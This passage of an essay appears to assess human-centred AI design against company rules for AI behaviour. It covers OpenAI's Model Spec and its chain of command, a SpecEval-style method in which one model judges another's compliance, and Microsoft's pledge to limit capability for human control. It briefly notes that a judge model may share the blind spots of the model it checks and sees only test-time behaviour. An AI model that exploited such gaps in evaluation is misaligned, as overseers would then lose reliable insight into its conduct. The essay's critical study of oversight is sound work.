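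Writing a rule is also much easier than getting a model to follow it. Constantin reports that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. *SpecEval* (2025) describes a way to measure the gap. One AI model responds to prompts, and a second judges whether each response follows a given statement in the developer's published document. The main version uses two models from the same company to test whether its products are consistent with its own rules. Outsiders can carry out this sensible check, but the judge may share the blind spots of the model it judges. Like an evaluator looking at a screen, the judge can also assess only what the model does during a test.

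Both documents promise human control, but they don't give everyone the same amount. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a chain of command in which OpenAI writes the Spec and sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work within both sets of limits. The applicant in 212th place has no position in this chain and can't give the model instructions. Under the value of care, the model is meant to attend to the circumstances of people it affects, which is more than most interface guidelines do for them, but the applicant has to depend on that care.

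OpenAI also now lets users override its rule on controlling side effects, though Mowshowitz notes that the change may make no practical difference. The change still deserves attention because the side effects of a user's request often fall on other people.

OpenAI invites the public to say where they disagree with its new Model Spec. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes such feedback as a way to "help keep humanity in control" of how AI behaves. People who respond may well improve the text, but they have no vote, because OpenAI decides which comments to act on. The invitation is still better than the usual practice of training a model on rules that nobody outside the company has read.

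### How capable to make it, and whether to build it

Microsoft has gone further than most promoters of human-centred AI in treating capability as something to limit. In November 2025 it said it would put human control first "at the expense of maximum capability" (Albergotti, 2025, *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*). Microsoft AI's *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* describes very advanced AI that works mostly on particular problems within limits, rather than an "unbounded and unlimited entity with high degrees of autonomy".

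Shneiderman is right that a phone camera can automate more and still give its user more control. But his framework makes it easy to overlook what Microsoft's statement implies, which is that with far more capable systems, a company may have to give up some capability to keep control, and so has to decide how much. Microsoft did not specify an amount. It made the promise while announcing a new team to build superintelligence, so it had already decided to try.

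Human-centred designers have little to contribute at present to the earlier decision about whether anyone should train a more powerful model. Their methods depend on observing users, and a model that does not exist has none. The companies' guidelines rarely cover even the much smaller question of whether AI would add value to a product. Shneiderman's regulators could in principle refuse permission, but his proposals are mainly about how organisations should build and check their systems.

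Human-centred AI can reasonably leave some problems to others. Someone who designs a good "undo" button has done something useful, even if they leave alignment to alignment researchers and job losses to unions and governments. This is a good defence of the Microsoft guidelines, which apply only to features that users see. It is a weaker defence of Shneiderman's larger claim that human-centred AI makes systems reliable, safe and trustworthy, because an agent's safety also depends on what its developers trained it to pursue.
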